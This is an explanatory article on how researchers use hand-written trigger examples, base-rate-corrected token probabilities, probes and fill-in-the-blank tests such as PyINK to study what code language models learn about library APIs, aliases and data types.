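# How trigger examples and probes show what code language models learn about libraries and data types

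## Code models, libraries and types: what is being asked

A code model is a language model trained wholly or largely on source code. Programmers use these models to finish a half-written line, write a function from a description, or add missing notes to old code. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions about a very large number of programs. Anything the model learns about libraries (collections of ready-made code that other programs can call) and data types comes from regularities in its training text, because no one writes into the model a list of a library's functions or the rules that separate a number from a piece of text.

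Researchers study what code models have learned in two ways. They write trigger examples, which are inputs chosen because the model's predictions on them show something it has learned. (These are unrelated to the hidden triggers in backdoor attacks.) They also examine the numbers the model computes on the way to a prediction, often with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from those numbers.

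### Tokens and three kinds of prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. In code, a token is often smaller than a name, because programmers invent names freely. Pradel and Chandra (2020), in *Neural Software Analysis*, report several million different identifiers in a corpus of only a few thousand projects, and the number keeps growing as projects are added. A tokenizer therefore splits rare names into more common parts. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, builds these parts by joining characters that often appear next to each other. Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion*, show that such a tokenizer may split `array_inner_product` into `array`, `_`, `in`, `ner`, `_`, `prod` and `uct`. Because the splits depend on frequency, they may not fall where a reader would put them.

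Most current code models learn by next-token prediction. For a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the model computes at each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Training lowers the sum

−Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The correct answer is simply what the programmer wrote, so almost any code can serve as training material.

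Svyatkovskiy and colleagues also give an example of what a model can learn this way. A programmer has created two arrays with jax, a numerical library, and has typed `array_inner_product = array1.`. Many methods could legally come next, and a traditional editor would list them alphabetically, starting with `all` and `any`. The new variable's name suggests `dot`, which computes an inner product. A model that regularly ranks `dot` first after such names shows an association, which is a regular link between a cue in the input and an output such as a library, a function or a type.

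In masked prediction, training hides a token anywhere in the text, and the model has to predict it from the code on both sides. CodeBERT, an earlier code model, learned partly in this way. The format is also a convenient test, called a cloze test. In *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?*, Zhuo, Du and colleagues (2023) hide, for example, the token `lin` in `numpy.linalg.multi_dot` and ask the model to fill the gap in `numpy.____alg.multi_dot`. Because `alg` stays visible, this is easier than supplying the whole name.

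A model that reads strictly from left to right cannot use the text after the gap. Fill-in-the-middle training removes that limit without changing the model's design. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut a document at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, and move the middle to the back. A special marker token opens each piece. The model is then trained on the rearranged text with ordinary next-token prediction, so it predicts the middle after reading both the beginning and the end. To fill a gap, a user supplies the beginning, the end and the marker that opens the middle, and the model writes until it produces an end-of-text token. The missing piece can have any length, whereas masked training usually covers short gaps.

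Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both with this rearrangement applied to half of the training documents and without it. Both versions were about equally good at ordinary left-to-right prediction. One use they list is writing import statements, which appear at the top of a file, before the code that depends on them.

### Libraries, imports and aliases

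*Modules*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, describes a module as a file of definitions that other programs can load, and a package as a set of modules under dotted names, so `A.B` means the submodule `B` of the package `A`. "Library" is a looser everyday word for one or more packages published for others to use. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and parameters it offers to programs.

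NumPy, a widely used Python library for arrays and matrices, keeps its linear algebra in a module called `linalg`. That module contains `multi_dot`, a function that multiplies several matrices. The whole dotted path, `numpy.linalg.multi_dot`, is the function's fully qualified name. A program can reach the function in several ways:

```python
import numpy
numpy.linalg.multi_dot([A, B, C])

import numpy as np
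np.linalg.multi_dot([A, B, C])

from numpy.linalg import multi_dot
multi_dot([A, B, C])
```

All three calls run the same code. The second import gives the library an alias, `np`, which the program can then use in place of the full name. Python accepts any legal name as an alias, so after `import numpy as q`, the correct call begins with `q.linalg`. Nearly everyone writes `np` by convention.

A correct call therefore depends on both the library and the file. The path `linalg.multi_dot` is defined by NumPy, and a model can get it only from training or from documentation in its input. The start of the call depends on the file's import line. Zhuo and colleagues observe that human developers find it easy to match the call to the import, and that people have mostly assumed, without checking, that models learn to do this from examples.

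### Types, and code that does not state them

A type is, roughly, a set of possible values and the operations that can be performed on them. Python's *Type system concepts*, part of the specification for type checkers, describes `bool` as the set containing `True` and `False`, and `str` as the set of all Python strings. In a statically typed language such as Java, a checker assigns a type to every expression before the program runs, and a program with a type error normally will not run. A dynamically typed language has no such step, but its values still have types, and the system checks many operations as they happen, so adding a number to a string fails when the program attempts the addition.

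Gradual typing combines the two. The programmer can annotate some variables, parameters and return values with types, as in `edge_length: float`, and leave the rest unannotated. Type-annotated Python and TypeScript, a typed extension of JavaScript, both work this way. The annotations are for checkers, editors and human readers; Python does not enforce them at run time, according to the documentation of its *typing* module. A checker treats a parameter without an annotation as `Any`, the unknown type, and allows every operation on it.

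For unannotated Python, then, neither the program text nor a silent checker states what a parameter is supposed to hold. One has to work it out from what the code does with it. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, use this small function:

```python
def palindrome(s: ____):
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The expression `s[::-1]` is `s` in reverse order, and the function returns whether the two are equal. The expected annotation is `str`. All the evidence from how `s` is used comes after the gap, so Lucchetti and Guha pose the task as fill-in-the-middle. The text before the gap ends with `s:`, and the text after it contains the rest of the signature and the body.

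The body rules out `int`, since Python cannot reverse a number this way. But a list can also be reversed and compared with the original, so a type checker would accept `list` here, and it would also accept `Any`. `str` is the natural choice partly because of the word "palindrome", and perhaps because of the letter `s`. Pradel and Chandra point out that a developer could sometimes reasonably choose more than one annotation. In their experiments, Lucchetti and Guha treat the original programmer's annotation as the correct one.

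### Good predictions from shallow cues

Names are evidence about types, and human readers routinely rely on them. TypeWriter, a type-prediction tool from Facebook that Pradel and Chandra describe, is designed to use them. In their example, a method of a tic-tac-toe program returns a variable called `has_three_in_a_row`, and the comment above it describes the result in a phrase that begins "Returns whether". Both suggest a Boolean, even to a reader who hasn't seen how the program computes the value.

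The trouble is that nothing binds a name to a type. If a programmer renames a variable consistently throughout a program, the program behaves exactly as before. Lucchetti and Guha give the example of a model that annotates a variable as an integer because it is called `n`, and they call text features of this sort distractors. Such a rule would serve a model well on most code, since a variable called `n` usually is an integer. Training favours any regularity that improves prediction, whether or not it has to do with the operations that fix the type. Test programs from the same public sources contain the same regularity, so a high score on them does not tell the two apart. It takes a less typical program to do that:

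```python
def f(n):
    return n.upper() + "!"
```

Here `n` has to be a string, and a model that answers `int` has relied on the variable's name. The palindrome function is a less informative test because its names and operations suggest the same type. Libraries raise a similar problem. After `import numpy as np`, a model might complete `np.` correctly because it has connected it to the import, or because `np.` precedes NumPy functions in a huge number of files.

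The answer also matters to people outside interpretability research. Libraries change, and a model can keep writing calls that the maintainers have deprecated (marked for replacement or removal). *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites a figure of 37.4% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed, even with internet search, on a task where the right function was `torch.special.i0` or `scipy.special.i0`, depending on the library version.

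A model can also write an import for a package that does not exist. That is a security problem as well as a bug, because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

For types, the question is whether programmers can rely on the annotations a model predicts. Lucchetti and Guha list companies, including Airbnb, Dropbox and Slack, that spent years adding types by hand to programs of several million lines. A model could save much of that work, but it is hard to trust one that changes its prediction when someone renames a variable. Models also make type errors when they write code from scratch. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) cites a study of generated TypeScript in which failed type checks accounted for nearly 94% of compilation errors.

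### Activations and the residual stream

Inputs and outputs alone leave a good deal open about how a model arrives at an answer, so researchers also look at the computation in between. A code model of the usual design, a transformer, first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector at that position and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to what is already there:

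new vector = old vector + update from this layer

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. CodeLlama-7B, one of the two models that Gorgone and Carcassi study, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

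The palindrome prompt ends with the marker that opens the middle. Lucchetti and Guha explain that in early layers the vector at that position mostly reflects the marker itself, and that later layers gradually turn it into a prediction. The marker is the same token in every prompt of this kind, so if its activation differs systematically between functions that handle strings and functions that handle numbers, the difference must come from the surrounding code.

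This kind of work needs access to a model's internals, and much of it uses open models of modest size. The models in these two papers have between one and seven billion parameters. It is uncertain whether the largest commercial systems work the same way.

### Three claims to keep apart

Saying that a code model "understands" strings or NumPy can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the model's output shows an association. For example, the model tends to write `str` as the annotation in functions like `palindrome`, or to call NumPy functions in files that import NumPy. Predictions alone can establish this, given enough varied inputs. The claim holds whether the model relies on the reversal in the function body or on the letter `s`.

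A different claim is that one can read the type or the library from the model's activations. The usual evidence is a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict the type from the activation vector and tested on programs it was not trained on. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can extract, but the model may not use it. Names and operations leave traces in the activations, and some of those traces may not affect the next token. Gorgone and Carcassi report that types are readable in both of their models, but say that linear probes cannot prove that the information plays a causal role in generating code.

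The most demanding claim is that the model uses this information to make its prediction. To test it, a researcher has to change the activation while the model runs and see whether the annotation or the call changes as the claim predicts. The researcher also has to compare the results with those of random changes, since almost any disturbance will alter some outputs. Lucchetti and Guha did this for types and concluded that their models contain a causal mechanism for type prediction. On their reading, however, the vectors they added do not stand for `str` or `int`, but push the model towards the task of predicting a type at all. An intervention can therefore work without showing that the model was using the type of `s`. What more it would take to say that a model represents a type depends on the criteria one sets for "represents".

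## Trigger examples written by hand

A trigger example is the cheapest evidence for the weakest of these claims, that a model's output links some cue in the code with a library or a type. It takes a few lines of code and one run of the model. (Activating examples, the inputs on which a particular neuron is active, belong to a different method.)

### Building one

Writing a trigger example by hand starts with a suspected association, stated precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. One such hypothesis is that after a line imports NumPy under some alias, the model gives more probability to NumPy's functions when the alias appears again. This specifies a cue, an output and a direction, while "the model knows NumPy" is too vague to test.

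Next comes the shortest code that should elicit the output. Every extra line is another possible cause of the prediction, so docstrings, helpful variable names and second imports stay out unless the hypothesis is about them. Two lines are enough here:

```python
import numpy as q
m = q
```

The code stops just before the token that depends on the association. Here that token is `.zeros`, `.array` or the start of another NumPy call, including the dot. The example uses an unusual alias because `np` would suggest NumPy even in a file with no imports.

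For types, a similar example can consist of an argument name and an unfinished annotation:

```python
def f(count:
```

If the model links the name `count` with integers, ` int` should rank high. The name comes before the gap, so this test needs no fill-in-the-middle prompt.

The last step is to read the model's probabilities for the next token. The model produces one number zᵢ, called a logit, for each token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

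P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models*, a teaching notebook, goes through this calculation and lists the most likely tokens for a prompt. A ranked list gives more information than a completion, which would show only one of `.zeros` and `.array` even if their probabilities were 0.30 and 0.28. The probability of an expected answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

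### Correcting for how common the answer is

Suppose a model is given the comment `# array math:` and, on the next line, the word `import`, and it assigns ` numpy` a probability of 0.60. (All numbers in this example are invented.) NumPy is one of the most frequently imported Python libraries, so the same model might assign it 0.30 after `import` with no comment. The 0.60 would then overstate how strongly the model associates array math with NumPy, because half of that probability is present without the comment.

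The remedy is to run the prompt twice, with and without the cue, and compare:

score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀)

Here y is the expected answer, x is the full prompt, and x₀ is the same prompt without the cue. A score of zero means the cue made no difference. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that it doubled the probability. These are invented figures for four examples:

| Cue | Rest of the prompt | Answer y | P(y given x) | P(y given x₀) | Score |
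|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `# array math:` | `import` | ` numpy` | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| `# build website:` | `import` | ` flask` | 0.20 | 0.005 | 3.69 |
| `import numpy as np` | `m = np` | `.zeros` | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| `import numpy as q` | `m = q` | `.zeros` | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 6.68 |

In the first two rows, Flask, a library for building websites, has a third of NumPy's probability, but its cue had a much larger effect. The last two rows show why the odd alias matters, since the import line makes hardly any difference with `np`. The score should still appear next to the raw probability, because a cue that raises an answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 scores 2.3 even though the model remains very unlikely to write that answer.

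In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested a score of this form on English multiple-choice questions. For a prompt such as "The bar closed because", they divided the probability of each answer by its probability after "because" alone. They kept that one word because the models' estimates varied wildly with no context. For the same reason, x₀ is better if it is still recognisable code of the same kind.

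In their tests, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters got 58.5% of one set of yes/no questions right by choosing the answer it found more likely given the question, and 62.2% when it chose without seeing the question. Dividing by the base rate often helped. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on a set of science questions, OpenBookQA, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on the easier half of another science set, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%, so the correction doesn't always help a model pick the right answer. A trigger example has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether the cue had an effect.

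Base rates also differ between models. *Compressed code* (Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov, 2026) measured the total probability that a model with no prompt begins with a programming keyword such as `import` or `def`. It was 0.0902 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and between 0.0011 and 0.0062 for the distilled DeepSeek models in the comparison. If two models complete the same trigger example with different probabilities, part of the difference may come from their base rates rather than the cue.

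In the type example, the researcher can't simply delete the cue, because `def f(:` is not valid Python. A bland name such as `x` could replace `count`, but `x` often holds a number and so carries a hint of its own. One way round this is to use two informative names and two types:

[log P(int | count) − log P(str | count)] − [log P(int | title) − log P(str | title)]

If the model favours `str` whatever the name, that preference appears in both brackets and cancels. With invented probabilities of 0.60 for `int` and 0.10 for `str` after `count`, and 0.05 for `int` and 0.70 for `str` after `title`, the result is 1.79 + 2.64 = 4.43. The name has a large effect in this example, and the calculation doesn't need a neutral name as a baseline.

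### Early demonstrations

Hobbyists and teachers were publishing examples of this kind when few people had access to GitHub Copilot, the first widely known coding assistant. *The Github Copilot you have at home* presents GPyT, a small GPT-2 model that a programmer trained from scratch on about 80 GB of Python from GitHub. Given the bare word `import`, GPyT wrote:

```python
import numpy as np
import pytest
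import pandas as pd
```

The model's card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, gives the same lines as the expected output. They fairly represent what GPyT writes by default, but the prompt contains no cue, so in the score's terms it is an x₀ without an x. GPyT then wrote a test class for pandas dataframes, with a comment, `GH#17043`, that looks like an issue number from the pandas project. It may have been reproducing something close to a file from its training data.

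A later set of prompts on the same page is more informative. Each began with two worked pairs, `# graphing:` followed by `import matplotlib` and `# web requests:` followed by `import requests`, and ended with a new comment. After `# array math:` GPyT wrote `import numpy as np`, after `# neural networks` it imported layers from Keras, and after `# build website` it imported Flask. Only the last comment changed, so each prompt is a control for the others. The NumPy result is the weakest evidence that the comment mattered, since GPyT also produced NumPy with no cue. The Keras and Flask results are harder to explain by frequency, although without probabilities we can't tell how close GPyT came to importing something else.

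Hugging Face's *Training a causal language model from scratch*, a chapter of an online course, similarly tested a small CodeParrot model with 124 million parameters. Two prompts each defined two arrays and included a comment. For "create scatter plot with x, y" the model wrote `plt.scatter(x, y)`, and for "create dataframe from x and y" it wrote `df = pd.DataFrame({'x': x, 'y': y})`. Neither prompt contained an import, so the model supplied the aliases `plt` and `pd` itself. It also completed a request for mean income per profession with a `groupby` call, and put the number 300 from a comment into the right parameter of a scikit-learn random forest.

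These completions are less surprising given the training data. The course kept only files that contained the name pandas, sklearn, matplotlib or seaborn, about 3% of the original collection. `plt` and `pd` are very common in such files, so this model must produce them at a far higher base rate than one trained on all of GitHub. According to the chapter, the model would need more thorough evaluation before real use.

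These models were weak. Even the full-size *CodeParrot* from Hugging Face, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 3.99% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, on the first attempt. Today anyone can repeat such experiments with a much stronger open model. The web page *Source Code Entropy (Qwen3-4B)* accepts pasted code and shows the probability Qwen3-4B assigns to each token after the first, along with the negative logarithm of that probability. Pasting a trigger example with its expected answer, once with the cue and once without, gives both terms of the score.

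### What one example proves

One successful example proves that a particular model, with its tokenizer, makes a particular prediction on that exact text. If someone claims that the model cannot produce a certain function name, one prompt on which the name ranks first refutes the claim.

A high score on a trigger example doesn't show how the model made the prediction, or whether the prediction would hold if the surrounding code changed. A high score for `import numpy as q` shows that the import line affected the prediction, but there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have connected `q` with NumPy, or the word `numpy` may make `.zeros` more likely after any name. Telling these apart requires further edits, such as swapping identifiers in a file with two imports. A model that has memorised a file will also complete its lines correctly, even if it has learned nothing that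 applies to other files.

### Choosing examples after seeing the output

Suppose a researcher tries twenty prompts, and each has an independent 10% chance of producing a striking completion for reasons unrelated to the suspected association. The chance of at least one striking completion is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the researcher publishes only a striking one, readers cannot tell it from a real effect.

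Trying things out is still a good way to find hypotheses, and the GPyT page does this openly. Its author tries a prompt, looks at the result and adjusts. He also wrote one function that keeps only the next line of output and another that stops at the first repeated line. Trimming the output makes the model look better, but the page also shows much of the untrimmed text, including many repeated calls to `plt.plot(x, y)`.

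The remedy is to separate exploration from testing. Once a pattern looks promising, the researcher writes new prompts. Before running them, the researcher records the expected answers, the version without the cue, and what will count as success. The researcher then reports every prompt, including the failures. PyINK, a large set of fill-in-the-blank tests of API names, extends this idea by applying one format to a long list of names.

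### Wording and whitespace

The form of a prompt can strongly affect a language model's output. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews research on this effect and cites a comparison of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. It also cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model.

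Part of this sensitivity to prompt wording may come from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They trace much of the reported sensitivity to log-likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching, which miss correct answers that are worded differently. This objection applies to trigger examples because they use token probabilities. In Python, `List[int]` and `list[int]` can both annotate a list of integers, so they compete for probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. A researcher can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which answers are equivalent and adding up their probabilities.

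That objection doesn't account for the results for code that Li, Deng and Nie (2025) report in *TokDrift*. They made semantics-preserving edits, which change a program's text but not its behaviour, and gave the original and edited programs to nine models for bug fixing, summarising and translation. They judged the results by running tests, so a correct answer in an unusual form still counted. On average, spacing edits changed 8.29% of the affected cases from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

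Average accuracy can hide this. When Li and colleagues added a space after each dot in Python inputs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely changed, from 76.17% to 76.30%. Yet across all the spacing edits, 5.71% of this model's affected cases flipped between correct and incorrect. Gains and losses cancel out in a benchmark with hundreds of problems, but a single trigger example could be one of the cases that flip. So it makes sense to write several versions of each example, with different comments, spacing and incidental names, and to report the range of scores along with the average.

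### Token boundaries

In one case in *TokDrift*, whether the model translated a function's name correctly depended on how the tokenizer split `.factorial`. Without a space after the dot, the tokens were `.factor` and `ial`, and the model mistranslated the name. Adding a space changed the tokens to `.` and ` factorial`, and the translation was correct.

Token boundaries matter even more at the end of a prompt. Many tokenizers join a dot to the letters after it, so `.zeros` may begin with a token such as `.zeros` or `.zero`. With such a tokenizer, the dot in a prompt that ends in `q.` is a separate token. The model rarely or never saw a separate dot before `zeros` in training, so it gives `zeros` a low probability. The library example therefore stops at `q`. A prompt should not end with a space either, because most tokens for new words start with one.

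Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how much accuracy models lose when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. Their task required no knowledge of programming, because the model only had to continue a partial copy of code that appeared earlier in the prompt. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 5% of the time when the prompt ended mid-token after a punctuation mark, and 88% of the time when they moved the end of the prompt back to the nearest token boundary. One typical error was ` append` where `.append` belonged. Larger models were no better, and sometimes worse.

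Such endings are easy to produce by accident. With six of the study's seven tokenizers, at least half of the punctuation marks in code ended inside a longer token in each of the six programming languages. A researcher can avoid the problem by tokenizing the prompt and expected answer together and cutting at a token boundary. If the prompt has to end at a particular character, one option is token healing, which removes the last token and allows only continuations that begin with the removed text. It brought Qwen3-32B to 94% on the code task. Another option, ByteSampler, considers every token sequence compatible with the prompt. It reached 100% but required about one extra model run per prompt.

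### Sampling temperature

Software that generates text usually divides every logit by a temperature setting, T, before the softmax. This raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If ` numpy` has a probability of 0.6 and ` pandas` has 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the ratio is 2 to 1. It becomes 4 to 1 at 0.5 and about 1.4 to 1 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the top token, even when the runner-up is nearly as likely.

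A completion with no stated temperature is therefore hard to interpret. A low temperature can make a slight preference look like a certainty, and an unlikely completion drawn at a high temperature can be mistaken for a preference. Reading the probabilities at a temperature of 1 avoids both problems. Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities, in which case the best substitute is to draw many completions at a stated temperature and report the counts. With 100 draws and a true probability of 0.3, the observed share will typically be off by about five percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect large effects.

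### When a prompt fails

If a trigger example does not elicit the expected answer, the model may lack the association, the prompt may have ended inside a token, or the probability may have gone to an equivalent answer. For example, a researcher who saw only the 5% result from Xu and colleagues would wrongly conclude that Qwen3-32B cannot copy a line of code.

A model can also fail a test because the question is put to it in words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what models know about English. They measured the probabilities directly, for example those of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and they asked the model which word was most likely to come next. Across six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, the direct measurements generally did as well or better, and the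 two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

The models in that study are old, and current ones are probably better at answering questions about code. But the question still tests both whether the model has the association and whether it can report it, while an unfinished annotation tests only whether the model has it. Hu and Levy also found that minimal pairs, two items that differ in one place, revealed more than judgements of single sentences. This is another reason to compare `count` with `title` instead of testing `count` alone.

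A negative result is more convincing when the same prompt format works for other associations. If a model gives high scores to Flask and Keras but not to a third library, and all the prompts have the same form and end at token boundaries, the format is probably not the reason. Even so, the researcher can report only that the model did not show the association on these prompts, along with how many prompts there were and how they varied.

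## Fill-in-the-blank tests of API names

In 2023, Zhuo and colleagues used a method they called INK to build PyINK, a set of cloze tests that covers thousands of library functions. PyINK is large enough to estimate how often a model succeeds, which a few hand-picked prompts cannot do. The models they tested are now old and small, so the scores matter less than the test design, which has problems that later tests share.

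### From dotted names to tests

The names came from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of GitHub functions that was also used to train several of the models. Its Python part contains 457,461 functions. Zhuo and colleagues downloaded the repositories behind these functions, worked out which library function each call referred to, and obtained 79,754 distinct APIs from 8,294 libraries. They took names from these calls rather than directly from the libraries to avoid testing models on names that never occurred in training.

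Each fully qualified name splits at its dots into levels, so `tensorflow.compat.v2.boolean_mask` has four. At each level the test hides the first or last token, or the whole level if it is a single token, and the model sees everything else. In a trial with this name, CodeBERT-MLM, a version of CodeBERT trained only on masked prediction, ranked the right token first at every level except `v2`. The researchers wrote each name both as a call and as an import (`from tensorflow.compat.v2 import boolean_mask`), which gave 289,585 tests of each kind. Another 17,971 tests with aliases brought the total to 597,141.

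Tokenizers complicate comparisons between models. If one model has `linalg` as a single token and another splits it into `lin` and `alg`, hiding one token hides all of `linalg` from the first model but only half of it from the second. The researchers therefore used only tokens that appear in the vocabularies of all the models they compared. This makes the comparison fairer, but it probably biases the test towards common name parts, because rare ones are less likely to be in every vocabulary.

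The score is precision at k, or P@k:

P@k = (number of tests with the right token among the model's top k) / (number of tests)

P@1 counts only first choices. P@20 also gives credit for a right answer in twentieth place.

### How often the models filled the gap

These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Calls, P@1 | Calls, P@20 | Imports, P@1 | Imports, P@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
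| CodeBERT-MLM | 23.90 | 58.17 | 26.33 | 58.63 |
| CodeBERT-MLM-Python | 29.35 | 63.61 | 29.67 | 64.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 25.89 | 58.28 | 30.76 | 62.50 |
| PLBART-MT | 4.79 | 30.27 | 4.92 | 36.65 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0 | 44.2 | 20.3 | 50.5 |

CodeBERT-MLM-Python had extra training on Python, and GraphCodeBERT also learned from how values pass between variables. These two models did best, but they ranked the right token first in only about 30% of tests. The GPT-3.5-turbo figures come from random samples of 1,000 calls and 1,000 imports.

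PLBART's low scores probably reflect the test format as much as the model. CodeBERT learned to fill a gap with exactly one token. PLBART's training included gaps that stood for stretches of varying length, so the right answer was often not a single token. Zhuo and colleagues also attribute the difference to how the models were trained.

A further experiment added a short English description before each name, such as "file directory check" before `os.path.isfile`. This improved the results for calls by only about 2%. The descriptions came from another dataset, where each described a sequence of calls, so more specific descriptions might have helped more.

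### Names from libraries outside the training data

A model could fill these gaps by recalling names from its training data. To check this, Zhuo and colleagues tested three models trained on CodeSearchNet, separating APIs that occurred in the training data from those that did not. They removed from the unseen group any API whose library occurred in training. CodeBERT-MLM's P@1 on calls was 23.96% for seen names and 21.54% for unseen ones. The gap was wider for imports, where GraphCodeBERT scored 30.99% on seen names and 22.37% on unseen ones.

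The researchers call this impressive generalisation. Since a model can't have learned the contents of a library it hasn't seen, it must be using something that libraries have in common. The token counts suggest that this is the parts programmers build names from, such as `get`, `load` and `utils`. The unseen call tests hide only 1,288 distinct tokens, and 1,257 of these (97.59%) are also answers in the seen group. (The paper's text gives the two groups' totals in the opposite order, but the percentage works only this way round.) A model that has learned how Python names are usually formed can therefore fill in many of the blanks for a library it has never encountered.

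If a model can score 21.54% without having seen the library, much of the 23.96% for seen names may also reflect naming habits. A cue-free baseline like those used for single trigger examples, such as always guessing the most frequent tokens, would help interpret these scores.

### Replacing the usual alias

Each alias test has an import line and a call, with a blank somewhere after the alias. For each of the 17,971 original tests, Zhuo and colleagues made ten altered versions, using aliases that other modules have in real code. For example, `import numpy as np` might become `import numpy as simplejson`, with the call changed to match. A programmer would find the result odd, but the correct answer stays the same.

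CodeBERT-MLM-Python's P@1 fell only from 24.17% to 20.35%, and GraphCodeBERT's from 18.91% to 16.89%. The researchers conclude that the models handle aliases robustly. The individual predictions they print look less stable:

| Altered import | Call with gap | Right token | Model | Probability, usual alias | Probability, new alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `numpy as simplejson` | `np.____ccos(` | `ar` | GraphCodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.28 |
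| `numpy as simplejson` | `np.____ccos(` | `ar` | CodeBERT-MLM-Python | 0.39 | 0.03 or less |
| `pandas as IT` | `pd.HDF____(` | `Store` | CodeBERT-MLM-Python | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| `weka.flow.conversion as ip` | `conversion.____Through(` | `Pass` | GraphCodeBERT | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The calls appear here with their original aliases. In the first row, GraphCodeBERT's confidence in `arccos` fell by more than half, but `ar` was still its top prediction, just ahead of `eu` at 0.21, so P@1 did not change. In the last row, the right token became more likely, but the model ranked lower-case `pass` above it both times, so P@1 stayed the same. Only the two middle rows lower P@1.

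The average also hides changes in other ways. CodeBERT-MLM-Python already got about 76% of the tests wrong with the usual alias, so a different alias could not lower its score on those. The fall of 3.82 points is a net loss of about one in six of the tests it had got right. Gains may also have offset some of the losses, as they did with spacing edits in the experiments by Li, Deng and Nie. It would be more informative to report how many answers changed in each direction and how much the log-probability of the right token changed. For GraphCodeBERT's `ar`, the log-probability changed by log(0.28/0.94), or about −1.21.

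These four rows are illustrations, and the researchers don't present them as a random sample. The rows show that large changes happen, but not how common those changes are.

The new alias, `simplejson`, is the name of a real library for reading and writing JSON data, so this edit removes a helpful cue and adds a misleading one. A meaningless alias such as `q` would separate the two effects. The test also lacks a baseline without the import line, which would show whether the import affected the prediction.

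### What the format measures

In 220,236 of the 289,585 call tests (76%), part of the name at the tested level stays visible. A model can fill the blank in `np.____ccos(` just by knowing the word "arccos". The rest of the path can also reveal the answer. In one test, the hidden token is the lowercase `service` in `win32service.QueryServiceStatusEx`. GraphCodeBERT ranked it first with a probability of 0.33, but it could have copied the word from the function's name. The main results combine tests with and without visible fragments, so it isn't clear how much the fragments help.

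Each test also scores a single token. Zhuo and colleagues chose this because results for longer gaps depend on how each model assembles its answer. The choice is reasonable for a comparison, but the scores do not estimate how often a model would write a whole name correctly, because to write `multi_dot` in real code, a model has to produce every part in order without seeing the later ones.

GPT-3.5-turbo was also at a disadvantage because it is a chat model that writes from left to right, and the researchers asked it in English to print twenty numbered guesses for the gap. The order in which a model lists guesses need not match the probabilities it would assign them, a difference that Hu and Levy also found for English grammar. On the alias tests, which contain an import and look more like a program, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 26.8%, higher than every other model tested. Its lead over CodeBERT-MLM-Python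 is small for a sample of 1,000, but the score makes it less likely that a general lack of knowledge explains its 16.0% on calls. Zhuo and colleagues recommend adding worked examples to the prompt.

### When a model fails the instruction

A control experiment in *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a question format can be very misleading. The researchers were training new facts into existing models and needed to know whether a model had learned a library's parameters. They gave the model the start of a call, such as `obj = cyclopts.App(`, and asked it to finish the call by setting only the second parameter. A program then checked the result against the function's real signature. To set any parameter after the first, the model had to supply the right name.

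The first test covered Python's standard library, including the `csv`, `argparse` and `json` modules, which the models had certainly seen in training. Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters answered 0, 1 and 4 of 56 questions correctly, respectively, even with two worked examples in the prompt. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. These models tended to write a plausible full call, often with invented or extra parameters, where the task required just one parameter.

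Liu and colleagues then dropped the instruction and compared the log-probabilities each model gave to possible continuations of the call: the true parameter name, the function's other parameter names and four names from other functions. The three models now ranked the right name first in 17.9%, 25.0% and 28.6% of cases, against 10.6% expected by chance. With 56 questions, the smallest model's result is only weak evidence of knowledge.

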